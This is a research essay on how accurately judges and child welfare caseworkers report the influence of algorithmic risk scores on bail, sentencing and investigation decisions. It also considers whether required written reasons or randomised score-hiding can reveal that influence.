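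Most of these experiments used laypeople who had little at stake, and only Green and Chen used risk scores. ChatGPT's argument about a trolley also gave people reasons they could adopt and later mistake for their own. A bare score gives no reasons, so its influence may be easier to notice. But a judge who sees a high score may search the file for reasons to explain it, then remember those reasons instead of the score's influence.

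People sometimes overstate an influence too. The shoppers understated the influence of AI summaries, but the British family doctors whom Harries and colleagues studied mostly overstated what influenced them. This may be because people report the influences they think they should have. Doctors expect to consider many facts about a patient, whereas one shopper told Wang and colleagues, "I listen to people over AI". This could also explain why the English magistrates overstated the influence of the factors named in bail law.

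None of these studies tested that explanation. If it is right, the error in an official's account will depend on whether she thinks she should be using the score. A Wisconsin judge would probably understate the influence of a COMPAS score, while a caseworker whose agency expects staff to follow its tool might overstate the tool's influence.

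## Do officials' accounts of using scores match what they do?

Few of the people in those experiments had ever set bail or decided whether to investigate a family. Researchers have also asked working officials how they use risk scores, and some have records of such officials' decisions. For a group as a whole, the accounts often fit the decisions reasonably well, but that is weak evidence that any one official's account is right.

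### Surveys and sentences in two states

Virginia was the first state to build a risk tool into its sentencing guidelines. The tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud for whom the guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. For those who score below a cut-off, it recommends an alternative, such as probation, drug treatment, or a jail term in place of prison. Judges may ignore the recommendation. New judges' training on the tool consisted of two slides. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) studied a year of sentences and surveyed the judges.

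In the 2016 fiscal year, 3,396 of the 7,416 people with a completed form scored as low risk, and judges gave 42% of them an alternative sentence. Judges also gave one to 23% of the people with higher scores, for whom the tool hadn't recommended it. The share of low-risk people who got an alternative varied by judge, from 7% to 85%.

Of the state's 161 circuit judges, 85 answered the survey. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result when sentencing these offenders, and about a third said they usually did. About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, while a third said they relied mainly on experience. One judge reported paying "very little attention" to the worksheets.

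Judges turned down the recommendation for 58% of low-risk people, but they could still have considered it every time, as their answers suggest. A judge who reports considering a recommendation is saying little more than that they saw it. Judges who say they "relied on it equally" are describing how much weight they gave it, which the sentencing figures can neither confirm nor refute. The difference between 42% and 23% doesn't measure the tool's influence either, since judges would have considered past convictions anyway.

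Another 1,027 people were eligible but had no form on file, and 40% of them received an alternative sentence, compared with 32% of everyone who had a form. We can't assume that these people were sentenced without a score, because 62% of their cases involved a written plea agreement, compared with 39% of the others, and the lawyers may have looked at the tool while bargaining.

One part of the judges' account has some support. Seven in ten rated local alternatives such as drug treatment as less than adequate, and three-quarters said having more of them would change how they sentenced. Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternatives to jail in districts with more treatment services. That agrees with what the judges said, though an outsider could have guessed it, since judges can't send people to treatment that isn't available. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether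 the judge who mentioned psychics rarely followed the tool, or whether those who claimed to rely on it did so more than their colleagues.

Pretrial judges report more agreement with their tools. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019) describes a survey by DeMichele and colleagues in 30 jurisdictions. According to Esthappan, 63% of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. A court could use its files to check how often decisions matched recommendations, but not how often judges agreed with the scores.

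Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 Pennsylvania criminal court judges about a risk instrument that the state had introduced in 2020, and almost all said they ignored it. Judges never see a score. If a person's risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form to prompt the judge to order a background report. Some judges did not know where on the form to look, and one, unconvinced that the county had such a tool, phoned a supervisor during the interview. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report.

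The state sentencing commission found in its own analysis that how often judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced. The judges' account therefore fits their behaviour as a group. It also fits the finding that British family doctors were more reliable when they denied an influence than when they claimed one. But this was easy to report correctly, because a judge who never looks at a box on a form can be fairly sure that it hasn't influenced her. She could much more easily be wrong if she read the score and decided to give it little weight.

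### The same judges, surveyed and tested

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, came closer to a direct comparison, because the same judges gave opinions about risk tools and then made decisions. The 170 judges, nearly all American, each read one of two versions of a case about Steve, an invented teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. In one version he had a history of violence, precarious housing and suspected gang ties. In the other he had a steady job and was close to his family. Some judges also read that a well-supported risk tool had rated him high or low risk, in line with the description. The experiment's results include only the 139 judges who passed two checks on whether they had read the case properly.

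In the survey, 56% of judges said tools deserve moderate emphasis in decisions about where to place an offender, and 27% said minimal emphasis. As a group, they disagreed that tools lead to more restrictive sentences or make decisions less fair and consistent.

The experiment partly supported these accounts. Among judges who read about the high-risk Steve, 56% of those who saw the rating recommended custody or another residential placement, compared with 49% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rating also had no detectable effect on judges' impressions of him, such as whether they thought he would be a lifelong criminal.

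The programmes that judges recommended for the high-risk Steve did change. With the rating, 96% favoured an intensive programme, compared with 79% without it. The evidence for this effect is borderline, because the test of whether the rating affected the high-risk and low-risk cases differently just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). The evidence is clearer that the rating made judges' programme recommendations for the high-risk Steve more alike (p = 0.009). So the judges seem to have been right that tools don't make decisions less consistent. Whether they were right that tools don't make sentences more restrictive depends partly on what counts as restrictive, because the intensive programmes included full-time residential treatment.

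The placement result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the rating had no influence. Only 28 judges saw the high-risk Steve with a rating and 45 saw him without one, so the figures are compatible with a true increase of 20 percentage points. The rating added little to what judges could work out from the description. And some judges who saw no rating may have assumed that someone had used a risk tool anyway, because they had just answered questions about such tools.

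Judges said how much emphasis tools should get in general, but nobody asked them whether the rating had affected what they recommended for Steve. Although the same people took part in both halves of the study, Jonnson and Viljoen don't report whether the rating had more effect on judges who favoured tools than on judges who distrusted them. If it had, that would be some evidence that judges' opinions of tools indicate how they use them.

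### When it helps to mention the score

Officials can also give a misleading account even if they know what influenced them. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of them. Judges there usually opened by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the decisions they would make that day. They said this before deciding any of the day's cases, so it could not have been a report of how they had decided them. Later, they cited a score when it supported an order that might prove unpopular. When the score didn't support their order, they tended to say "despite the" score and move on to their view of the case.

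The judges had good reason to care how their orders would look. If someone they release hurts somebody, the news may report it, and judges in one county had a rule of thumb about staying out of the next day's newspaper. They face no similar scrutiny for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, in ways that make harsher conditions look legitimate.

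The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that this selective use favours harshness. The judge who spoke most openly about using scores as a justification was describing how he defended lenient bonds to victims. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, said she would dismiss a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tiny amount of crack, and a low score for someone carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Several months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man accused of using such a weapon, although his lawyer had argued for release because of his low score. In the paper, Esthappan doesn't systematically measure how these habits affected who went to jail.

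Judge Garcia's case is a rare instance of a researcher hearing a judge's account of how she uses scores and then watching her decide. Her decision matched her account, in that she overrode a score in the kind of case where she had said she would. But this doesn't show how much scores influence her when she has no strong feelings about the charge.

Officials can also mention scores selectively, which is a separate problem from poor introspection. If Owen's judge has already decided to hold him because of the burglaries, she can cite a score of 5 in support or say that she is detaining him despite a 2, knowing that she would have held him either way. What she says about the score depends on how the victim, the press and the appeal court will react to the order. Counting how often she mentioned scores would show when she found them useful to cite, which could be quite different from when they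 influenced her.

Asking sooner or more precisely might help a judge who can't tell what influenced her decision, but it wouldn't help with one who has a reason to misreport it. Such a judge may be more candid with a researcher who promises not to name her, and the judge who admitted using scores as a justification began with "If I'm being honest". An appeal court, however, reads only what a judge was willing to say in public.

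A judge's reason for overriding a score can be the true cause of her decision and still be a bad reason. Judges often say that they have information about a case that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and suggestive evidence indicates that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The judges who did worse may still have been sincere about their reasons. For example, a judge could truthfully say that she detained a man because of his gun, but be wrong about how well the gun predicted his risk.

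### Judges thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon would expect a judge to give a better account while she is deciding than months afterwards. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting judges from districts that use the PSA to think aloud over Zoom as they decided invented bail cases. For each defendant, the judges saw the charge, the facts that go into the PSA, the scores, and a recommendation ranging from release without conditions to no release. They decided an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

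The recordings show fairly clearly what the judges attended to. They started with the type of charge and whether it involved violence, then scanned the person's record for anything odd, and came to the recommendation last. Several said they paid the scores little attention. One had "kind of pretty much disregarded" them, and another said, "I never look at these, honestly".

But some of the same judges also described deferring to the tool. One who had claimed to rely mostly on the facts of the case said a score of 1 or 6 was good enough to go by, and that only for scores of 3 to 5 would the judge go back to the individual risk factors. Another tended to accept the recommendation, for consistency, when it wasn't far from the judge's own view. These statements don't necessarily conflict, since a judge may look mainly at the facts in most cases and follow the score in the rest. But someone who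 heard only the first half of either account would have thought the tool hardly mattered.

A third judge reported being asked to go along with the recommendations while researchers evaluated the tool. But one of the paper's authors, who had attended the training, remembered judges being told that the decision was still theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. So the judge was wrong about the instruction but may have accurately reported its effect.

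The study can't show how much the PSA influenced the judges, because they always had it in front of them. Much of what they said was also not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. "I never look at these", for example, generalises about past cases, and a judge can be as wrong about that as in a later interview. Yacoby and colleagues warn that the accounts may not reflect the judges' actual reasoning, and that judges may want to play down a tool that threatens their sense of expertise.

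The study mainly tested a kind of explanation that shows a judge how the tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as one fewer missed hearing. The judges at first took these changes as real and began to reconsider their decisions. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they mostly ignored them. Four of the judges received extra training, after which nearly all of them could explain what the hypotheticals meant, but they ignored them too. The study suggests that judges may find it unnatural to imagine a case without its score, because their job is to decide about the person in front of them. It doesn't show that they are bad at it, because the hypotheticals concerned how the tool reached its recommendation rather than how the judge reached a decision.

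### Caseworkers talking to each other

Some officials think aloud as part of their job. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to discuss reports of abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county had just introduced a tool that scores a child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the scores. Those teams had instructions to discuss a report and reach a first decision before opening the score.

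The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for those in the middle. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't favor either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team was still unsure about a difficult case after getting an 8. A judge told Esthappan much the same about bail scores, as did the judge in the think-aloud study who relied on scores of 1 and 6. The transcripts make the two judges' accounts more believable, although nobody has checked either judge's orders.

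The caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with their decisions and looked for flaws in those that didn't. They said that a score gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it left out what was happening now. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19, arguing that the tool couldn't account for the fact that he had food and soap and had made it home from school.

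Some of these criticisms were fair, since the tool used only old records and not the current report. But the tool had the same limits when the caseworkers agreed with the score, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that supported their own judgment. These limits therefore can't fully explain why they rejected some scores and accepted others. The caseworkers were also sometimes wrong about how the tool worked. For example, they expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use those records.

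Scores rarely changed a decision. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," and the transcripts are largely consistent with this. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions. They found only two cases in which a team changed its mind after seeing a high score, and in both the team had at first decided against investigating.

The team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, and then saw that the score was 16. One caseworker urged the others to reconsider, saying that the only thing keeping her on the fence was the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratches. She had known about the cuts before she saw the score. In an interview a month later, she could have sincerely said that the team investigated because of the cuts, and she might not have mentioned the score.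 The transcript shows that she made this argument only after the team had seen the score.

In a later interview, she would have had to rely on her memory and explain herself to an outsider. In the meeting, she was trying to persuade colleagues who had read the same report. People in meetings can still be concerned about how a decision will look. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score". But the transcript recorded that worry, which probably would not have appeared in a formal statement of reasons.

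Transcripts contain only what people say, so they can miss a score's influence when it makes a caseworker more confident, or affects how she reads the next report, without her mentioning it. Teams that expected a score may also have had it in mind from the start, since they sometimes made a game of guessing it before they looked. They knew that researchers were recording them, but they chatted freely enough that Eiermann and colleagues doubt they censored themselves much. The method also suits a team better than a judge sitting alone, who may leave no record of a first decision.

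### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here compares what individual judges say about a risk score's influence with its measured influence on their decisions. Dhami's comparison of English magistrates' rankings with their decisions didn't include a risk score. The Colorado transcripts show teams rather than individuals, because the researchers couldn't follow a caseworker from one meeting to the next.

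Virginia can already calculate from ordinary records how often each judge follows the tool. A survey that identified the judges would therefore show whether those who say they rely on it follow it closer to 85% or 7% of the time. Judges would probably be less candid in such a survey, since few would put their names to a dismissive remark like the one about psychics. Researchers could reduce this problem by using codes instead of names to match judges' answers to their sentencing records, and by publishing only the overall result.

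Even then, the comparison would show only how often each judge agreed with the tool. Checking a judge's claim about the tool's influence also requires evidence of how she decides without a score.

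## What does recording reasons achieve?

Few courts could collect evidence of how each judge decides without a score. Requiring judges to record a reason, either for every decision or only for overrides, is much easier. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. They also note that written reasons are expected to constrain judges, partly because writing them takes effort and partly because someone may read them.

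A judge's recorded reason might accurately describe what caused the decision. Having to write it might make the judge think harder and decide differently. It might also give a defence lawyer or an appeal court something to check against the file. A rule that requires reasons can achieve one of these without the others.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Judges in China are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in past surveys most said that precedent played little or no role in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) had Chinese judges decide a realistic case and found that precedent seemed to influence them significantly. The judges typically read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but they rarely mentioned precedent in their reasons.

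This shows that written reasons can follow what the law allows a judge to cite rather than what the judge used. It is weak evidence about introspection, because the judges may have known what influenced them and left it out as the rule required. A Wisconsin judge who sentences someone more harshly because of a COMPAS score is in a similar position.

Such an omission may be hard to spot. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments with serving Chinese judges, which found that factors outside the law influenced decisions and that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Someone reading such an opinion would find a legal argument instead of the real cause. Neither of these studies involved risk scores. Judges in many courts are free to cite those, so they have less reason to leave the score out.

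### Writing before deciding

There is better evidence that writing reasons can change a decision. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on serving Chinese judges, using material that gave them negative feelings towards a defendant. Some judges had to write down their reasons before deciding, and others went straight to the decision. The material had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote their reasons first.

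In a second study, Liu had judges deliberate for a period before deciding, which reduced the bias about as much as writing reasons did. Writing may therefore help mainly by slowing judges down, in which case a compulsory pause would work as well and require less paperwork. In a third study, having someone else write the reasons, much as law clerks draft opinions for judges, reinforced the bias.

These results favour a rule under which the judge writes the reasons herself before she decides. A court that asks for reasons afterwards, or has its staff supply them, can't expect the same benefit. It is less clear that writing reasons first would reduce the influence of a risk score. Judges know they shouldn't punish a defendant for being unlikeable, so a moment's thought may be enough to stop them. But a score is evidence they are supposed to consider, and a judge who thinks carefully about it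 might reasonably give it more weight.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

Judges who write reasons may also decide differently because they expect someone to question them. As Hall (2015) notes, a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can reduce or amplify biases. According to the review, people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares how people reached their decisions, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

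A judge who explains why she overrode a risk score often knows her audience's views, because the court or legislature that requires the explanation also adopted the tool. If she gives her reason as she announces the order, she has already committed to a decision. Both circumstances make careful thought less likely.

Lerner and Tetlock's review favoured holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for how things turn out. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, a later paper, describes three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Being accountable for the process improved judgement in simple tasks, where each cue counts separately, but the advantage did not carry over to complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Bail decisions may be complex in this sense, because a missed hearing may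 mean something different if the person then left the state than if they turned up the next morning.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters who were held accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than those held accountable for process alone. It is harder to hold bail judges accountable for outcomes, because they never learn how the people they detain would have behaved.

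Thinking about reasons can also make a judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts than students who just rated them. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, introspection probably drew the jam tasters' attention to features that stood out but didn't matter.

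These findings are compatible with Liu's. Liu measured how much one improper influence affected the judges, whereas Wilson and Schooler measured the overall quality of people's choices. Writing down reasons could make a judge less biased against an unlikeable defendant but also lead her to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

The danger may be smaller for bail decisions than for choices of jam, however. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which analysis can then spoil. Bail judges' instincts may be less sound. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They estimate that about 69% of the judges would have had fewer missed hearings and new arrests if they had released the same share of defendants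 at random. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives little reason to think the judges had good instincts.

### Kentucky's few words on the phone

In June 2011, a Kentucky law called House Bill 463 began asking judges for a reason when they overrode a bail recommendation based on a defendant's risk level. Judges there usually set bail over the phone. A court employee described the defendant, the alleged offence and a risk level of low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges already received these levels before the law, which added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Albright explains that judges could override it by saying a few words to the employee, such as "flight risk".

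The recommendation did change decisions. Before the law, 32% of all defendants avoided money bail. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided it by 10 to 15 percentage points. The estimate of a 50% rise in marginal cases is less settled, because the abstract of another version of the paper gives 30–40%.

But judges still overrode the recommendation more often than they followed it. Stevenson and Doleac, in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, report that the median judge spared 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

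The effect also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Having to explain overrides evidently did little to prevent them. It may have contributed to the initial rise, but these figures can't separate its effect from the recommendation's, because the two began together and applied to the same cases.

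The reasons were also of little use to a reviewer. "Flight risk" is a conclusion, and it gives a defence lawyer no fact to dispute. Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. An auditor could learn almost nothing about why this happened from files that give only "flight risk" as the reason.

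Kentucky law requires written reasons in some situations. Under the 2011 text published by Justia, a court must explain in a written order why it refuses to release someone who has earned enough credit for days in jail to pay off their bail. FindLaw's *Kentucky Revised Statutes Title XL. Crimes and Punishments § 431.066* still includes this duty. A similar duty covers people facing certain drug charges. A 2015 bill before the Kentucky Legislature would have required the reasons in those drug cases to be "specific to the defendant", but those words do not appear in LegalFix's *KY Rev Stat § 218A.135* (2019). Without them, a judge who would have said "flight risk" aloud could perhaps satisfy the law by writing it down.

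Another Kentucky rule had a clearer purpose. The state tried a schedule of bail terms for certain non-violent charges, mostly for first offences. Judges could go below the schedule but had to record their reasons for going above it, which created a record for an immediate appeal (Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy, 2011). The defendant had an interest in reading those reasons, and a court could act on them.

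### Why agreeing is easier

New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act also requires a court to explain an order that goes against the risk assessment's recommendation. Rules like this one give judges a reason to follow the recommendation, because they only have to explain their decision when they depart from it.

Albright's model of bail decisions helps to show how this works. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant misses court or is arrested again if the judge doesn't set money bail, and $q$ the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail. Let $c_m$ be the cost to the judge's reputation if a lenient decision goes wrong, and $c_d$ the cost to her of detaining someone. She sets money bail when

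$$p\,c_m > q\,c_d.$$

A recommendation to release lowers $c_m$, because she can point to it if something goes wrong. A duty to explain overrides adds a further cost, $k$, which isn't in Albright's model. With a recommendation to release, she then sets money bail only when

$$p\,c_m > q\,c_d + k.$$

Suppose $p$ is 25%, $q$ is 50% and $c_d$ is 4, so the expected cost of setting money bail is 2. If $c_m$ is 10, the expected cost of leniency is 2.5, and she sets money bail. A recommendation to release lowers $c_m$ to 9 and the expected cost of leniency to 2.25, so she still sets money bail. But if having to explain that decision adds 0.5 to its expected cost, the total rises to 2.5, and she lets the defendant go without money bail, although she still thinks the risk is 25%.

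If the tool recommended detention, the same effort of explaining an override would push her towards jailing people she would otherwise release. This could not happen in Kentucky, because the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges could override that recommendation for any reason, and did so in over half of those cases. If they had to explain only their overrides, they would have to justify every release, but no detention, whenever the tool recommended detention.

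Such a rule also produces no record in the cases where the tool did most to change the outcome. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge would have released 32 of them without the recommendation, and releases 45 with it. If the tool never made her harsher, it changed the outcome for 13 people. The court has her reasons for the 55 people she didn't release, but she didn't have to give any for the 45 she released, who include all 13.

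The gap matters more when a tool recommends something harsh. Dane County's printout could recommend cash bail. If it did so for Owen, his judge would have to explain her decision only if she rejected the recommendation. She could follow it without giving a reason, even though she would have released him without the printout.

The missing cases would also mislead anyone who used the records to assess the tool. The caseworkers in Colorado criticised scores only when they disagreed with them. If they had written reasons only for overrides, the records would contain their complaints but no sign that they overlooked the same faults in scores they agreed with.

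### Choosing what to record

A duty to record reasons in every case, like the *Loomis* rule for sentencing, avoids this gap but requires far more writing. Judges with five minutes for a bail hearing would probably use stock phrases. A court could instead require full reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those in which the judge follows the tool. If the court told the judge that a case was in the sample before she decided it, she would have time to think about her reasons.

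When a judge writes her reasons also affects what they can show. If she writes them before she sees the score, the score can't have influenced them, and anyone can compare them with what she writes afterwards. Recording her first decision as well would help measure how much the score changed it. If she writes her reasons only after seeing the score, she may have looked for facts to match it.

Some courts would have to change their paperwork to get judges' reasons before the judges see the risk scores. In the city studied by Angelova and colleagues, judges generally decide before the hearing, from a report that shows the charges, criminal record, scores and recommendation together. A judge can hardly read the facts in it without seeing the tool's output. The court would have to provide the facts first and the scores later.

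Writing down her reasons before seeing the score can also make a judge feel committed to them and dismiss a score that should change her mind. This is a serious drawback if the tool predicts better than she does, as it does for most of the judges in that city.

A checklist is quicker to complete than free text, and researchers can count the answers. But it gives judges ready-made reasons, including some they wouldn't have thought of. Making people work through every factor may also worsen their decisions. In the course-choosing experiment, students who evaluated all the attributes moved further from expert opinion.

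Categories can also be too broad for a defendant to answer easily, even when they carry useful information. Pretrial officers in the same city can note aggravating factors that the tool doesn't consider. They did so in about 10% of cases, and in most of those the factor was a perceived threat to the community, which is hardly more specific than "flight risk". Angelova and colleagues still found that these factors predicted missed hearings and new arrests, and that the judges who did worse than the tool gave the factors too little weight.

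Free text lets a judge record the fact behind the category, but the Kentucky example shows that she may not do so. A short form could require a category, which researchers can count, and a line giving the fact and its source.

### What a useful override reason contains

Suppose that local rules recommend releasing Owen with regular check-ins, and that his judge sets cash bail instead. She could write:

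> Flight risk and danger to the community.

Or she could write:

> The defendant told the pretrial officer that he takes opioids daily and broke in to pay for them. The PSA does not count drug use. No treatment place is available until Monday. Bail is set at $1,000 and will be reviewed on Monday.

Owen's lawyer can only disagree with the vague entry. With the detailed one, she can read the officer's notes, check what the PSA counts, and phone other clinics about an earlier place. She can also point out that the judge considered Owen's drug use but not whether a warehouse worker could raise $1,000.

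A reason can be easy to check and still add no information beyond the score. If the judge had written "missed a hearing last year", the court file would have confirmed it, but the PSA had already counted that hearing. Such double counting seems to be common. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges who depart from a recommendation often do so because they penalise factors such as criminal history and charge grade more than the tool does. A judge may be right that a simple tool gives a factor too little weight, but she should have to say so and explain why.

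Angelova and colleagues' findings support asking for information that the tool lacks. They divided the judges into those who probably did worse than the tool when they overrode it and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and made very similar use of the facts it already counted. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state. Both facts are easy to cite in support of "flight risk", but neither was particularly predictive.

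In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker group reported giving more to race. The sample is small and the differences are only just distinguishable from chance, but the answers broadly fit the court records. These judges seem to have reported some of their weights correctly, at least as groups.

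None of this shows that Owen's drug use justifies holding him. The stronger judges were 9.9 percentage points less likely to set money bail for people with the same risk score, and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. The detailed entry would let a reviewer who knew this ask his judge why she hadn't released him on condition that he started treatment on Monday.

Recorded reasons could also help a court learn which kinds of override work. If judges release people against the tool's advice because of family support, the court can later count how many came back to court. It can't directly observe whether the people judges detained would have come back. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges who received similar cases more or less by chance but released different shares of defendants. Even with 37,855 cases, most of their estimates for individual judges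 were too imprecise to rely on, so a court would probably learn more by pooling cases with similar reasons across many judges than by ranking the judges.

Even a detailed reason can omit what changed the decision. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after police arrested a defendant who was out awaiting trial for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the share of unrelated defendants whom judges released fell by 5.4 percentage points. The fall was concentrated among people the tool classed as low risk, and those released were no less likely to miss court or be arrested again. A judge could have explained one of these detentions with accurate facts about the defendant, even though she would have released the same person a week earlier.

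## Can a score's influence be measured without asking?

Angelova and colleagues detected the effect of an unrelated arrest by comparing judges' decisions before and after it, without asking the judges. Researchers can similarly measure a risk score's influence by comparing decisions made with and without the score, then check what judges say against the result.

### An estimate before and after

The simplest method is to ask a judge to estimate the risk, show her the score, and ask again. The weight of advice is how far she moves towards the score, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

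$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a decision-maker estimates a defendant's chance of a new arrest at 30%, sees the tool's estimate of 70%, and revises hers to 42%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the tool's.

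The formula only works if the score and the judge's estimate are on the same scale. A PSA score of 5 out of 6 isn't a percentage, so a court would first have to look up how often people with that score are arrested again. The formula also gives odd results when the judge's estimate is close to the tool's. If a judge starts at 68%, sees 70% and ends at 72%, her weight of advice is 2, although she may only have wavered a little. If the two estimates are equal, the formula is undefined. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines reliance on an AI only for cases in which the person and the AI disagree. A score that confirms a judge's view may still make her surer of it, and this method wouldn't measure that.

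The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the decision changed. A judge who raises her estimate from 30% to 42% after seeing the score changes her decision if she detains people above 40%, but not if she detains them above 50%. A court that wants to know whether the score changed decisions should therefore record a provisional decision along with the first estimate.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) used this method with 531 laypeople, who read descriptions of 40 real offenders from Pennsylvania. Participants estimated the percentage chance that each offender would be arrested again within three years, and also made a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 of the offenders, about half the participants saw the tool's percentage together with the description. The others answered first, then saw the percentage and could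 revise their answers.

The average weight of advice was 0.37, excluding cases where the first estimate was already within five points of the tool's. The yes-or-no predictions moved much less. Participants changed 10.2% of them, and agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. These figures imply that about three in ten of the changes were away from the tool's prediction. Some of these may not have been rejections of its advice, because participants saw only a percentage and often predicted an arrest when they thought the chance was well below 50%.

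Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that estimating first protected people from anchoring. Those who estimated first ended up an average of 13.3 points from the tool's percentage, compared with 16.1 points for those who saw it from the start. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions agreed with the tool equally often and were almost equally accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best results an ideal decision-maker could have achieved differed between the groups. They therefore think the conclusion that the groups were similar should be re-examined.

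So asking for a first estimate can change the influence it is meant to measure. Perhaps people who had just written down 30% were struck by a score of 70%, or perhaps they thought being allowed to revise their estimate was a hint that they should.

The order also affected what people reported. Participants who estimated first said they had revised their risk estimates because of the tool in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the others. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first estimate may have made them more aware of the tool's influence. But like the British family doctors, they overstated the influence on their decisions. On average, they said they had revised 34% of their yes-or-no predictions, more than three times the true figure. A few very high answers raised that average, but the median was still 20%.

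The tool may also influence a person's first estimate. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied 46 people who diagnosed invented patients with an AI's help. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, they observed that repeated use could affect people's answers even before they saw the advice on a case. Similarly, a judge who has read PSA scores for years may have learned to estimate risk the way the PSA does. The difference between her two estimates would then show only what today's score added, and would miss how the tool had changed her thinking over those years.

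### Hiding the score at random

A court can measure a score's influence without asking a judge for two estimates by randomly showing her the score in some cases and hiding it in others. She decides each case once, as usual. Because the two groups of defendants should be alike on average, her decisions without the score show roughly what she would have done in the other cases had she not seen it.

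The Dane County trial used this design. In the first year's data, the printout had almost no effect on average. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* later grouped nearly the same cases by the tool's recommendation, including cases where the judge had not seen it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed, printout hidden | Judge agreed, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
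| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

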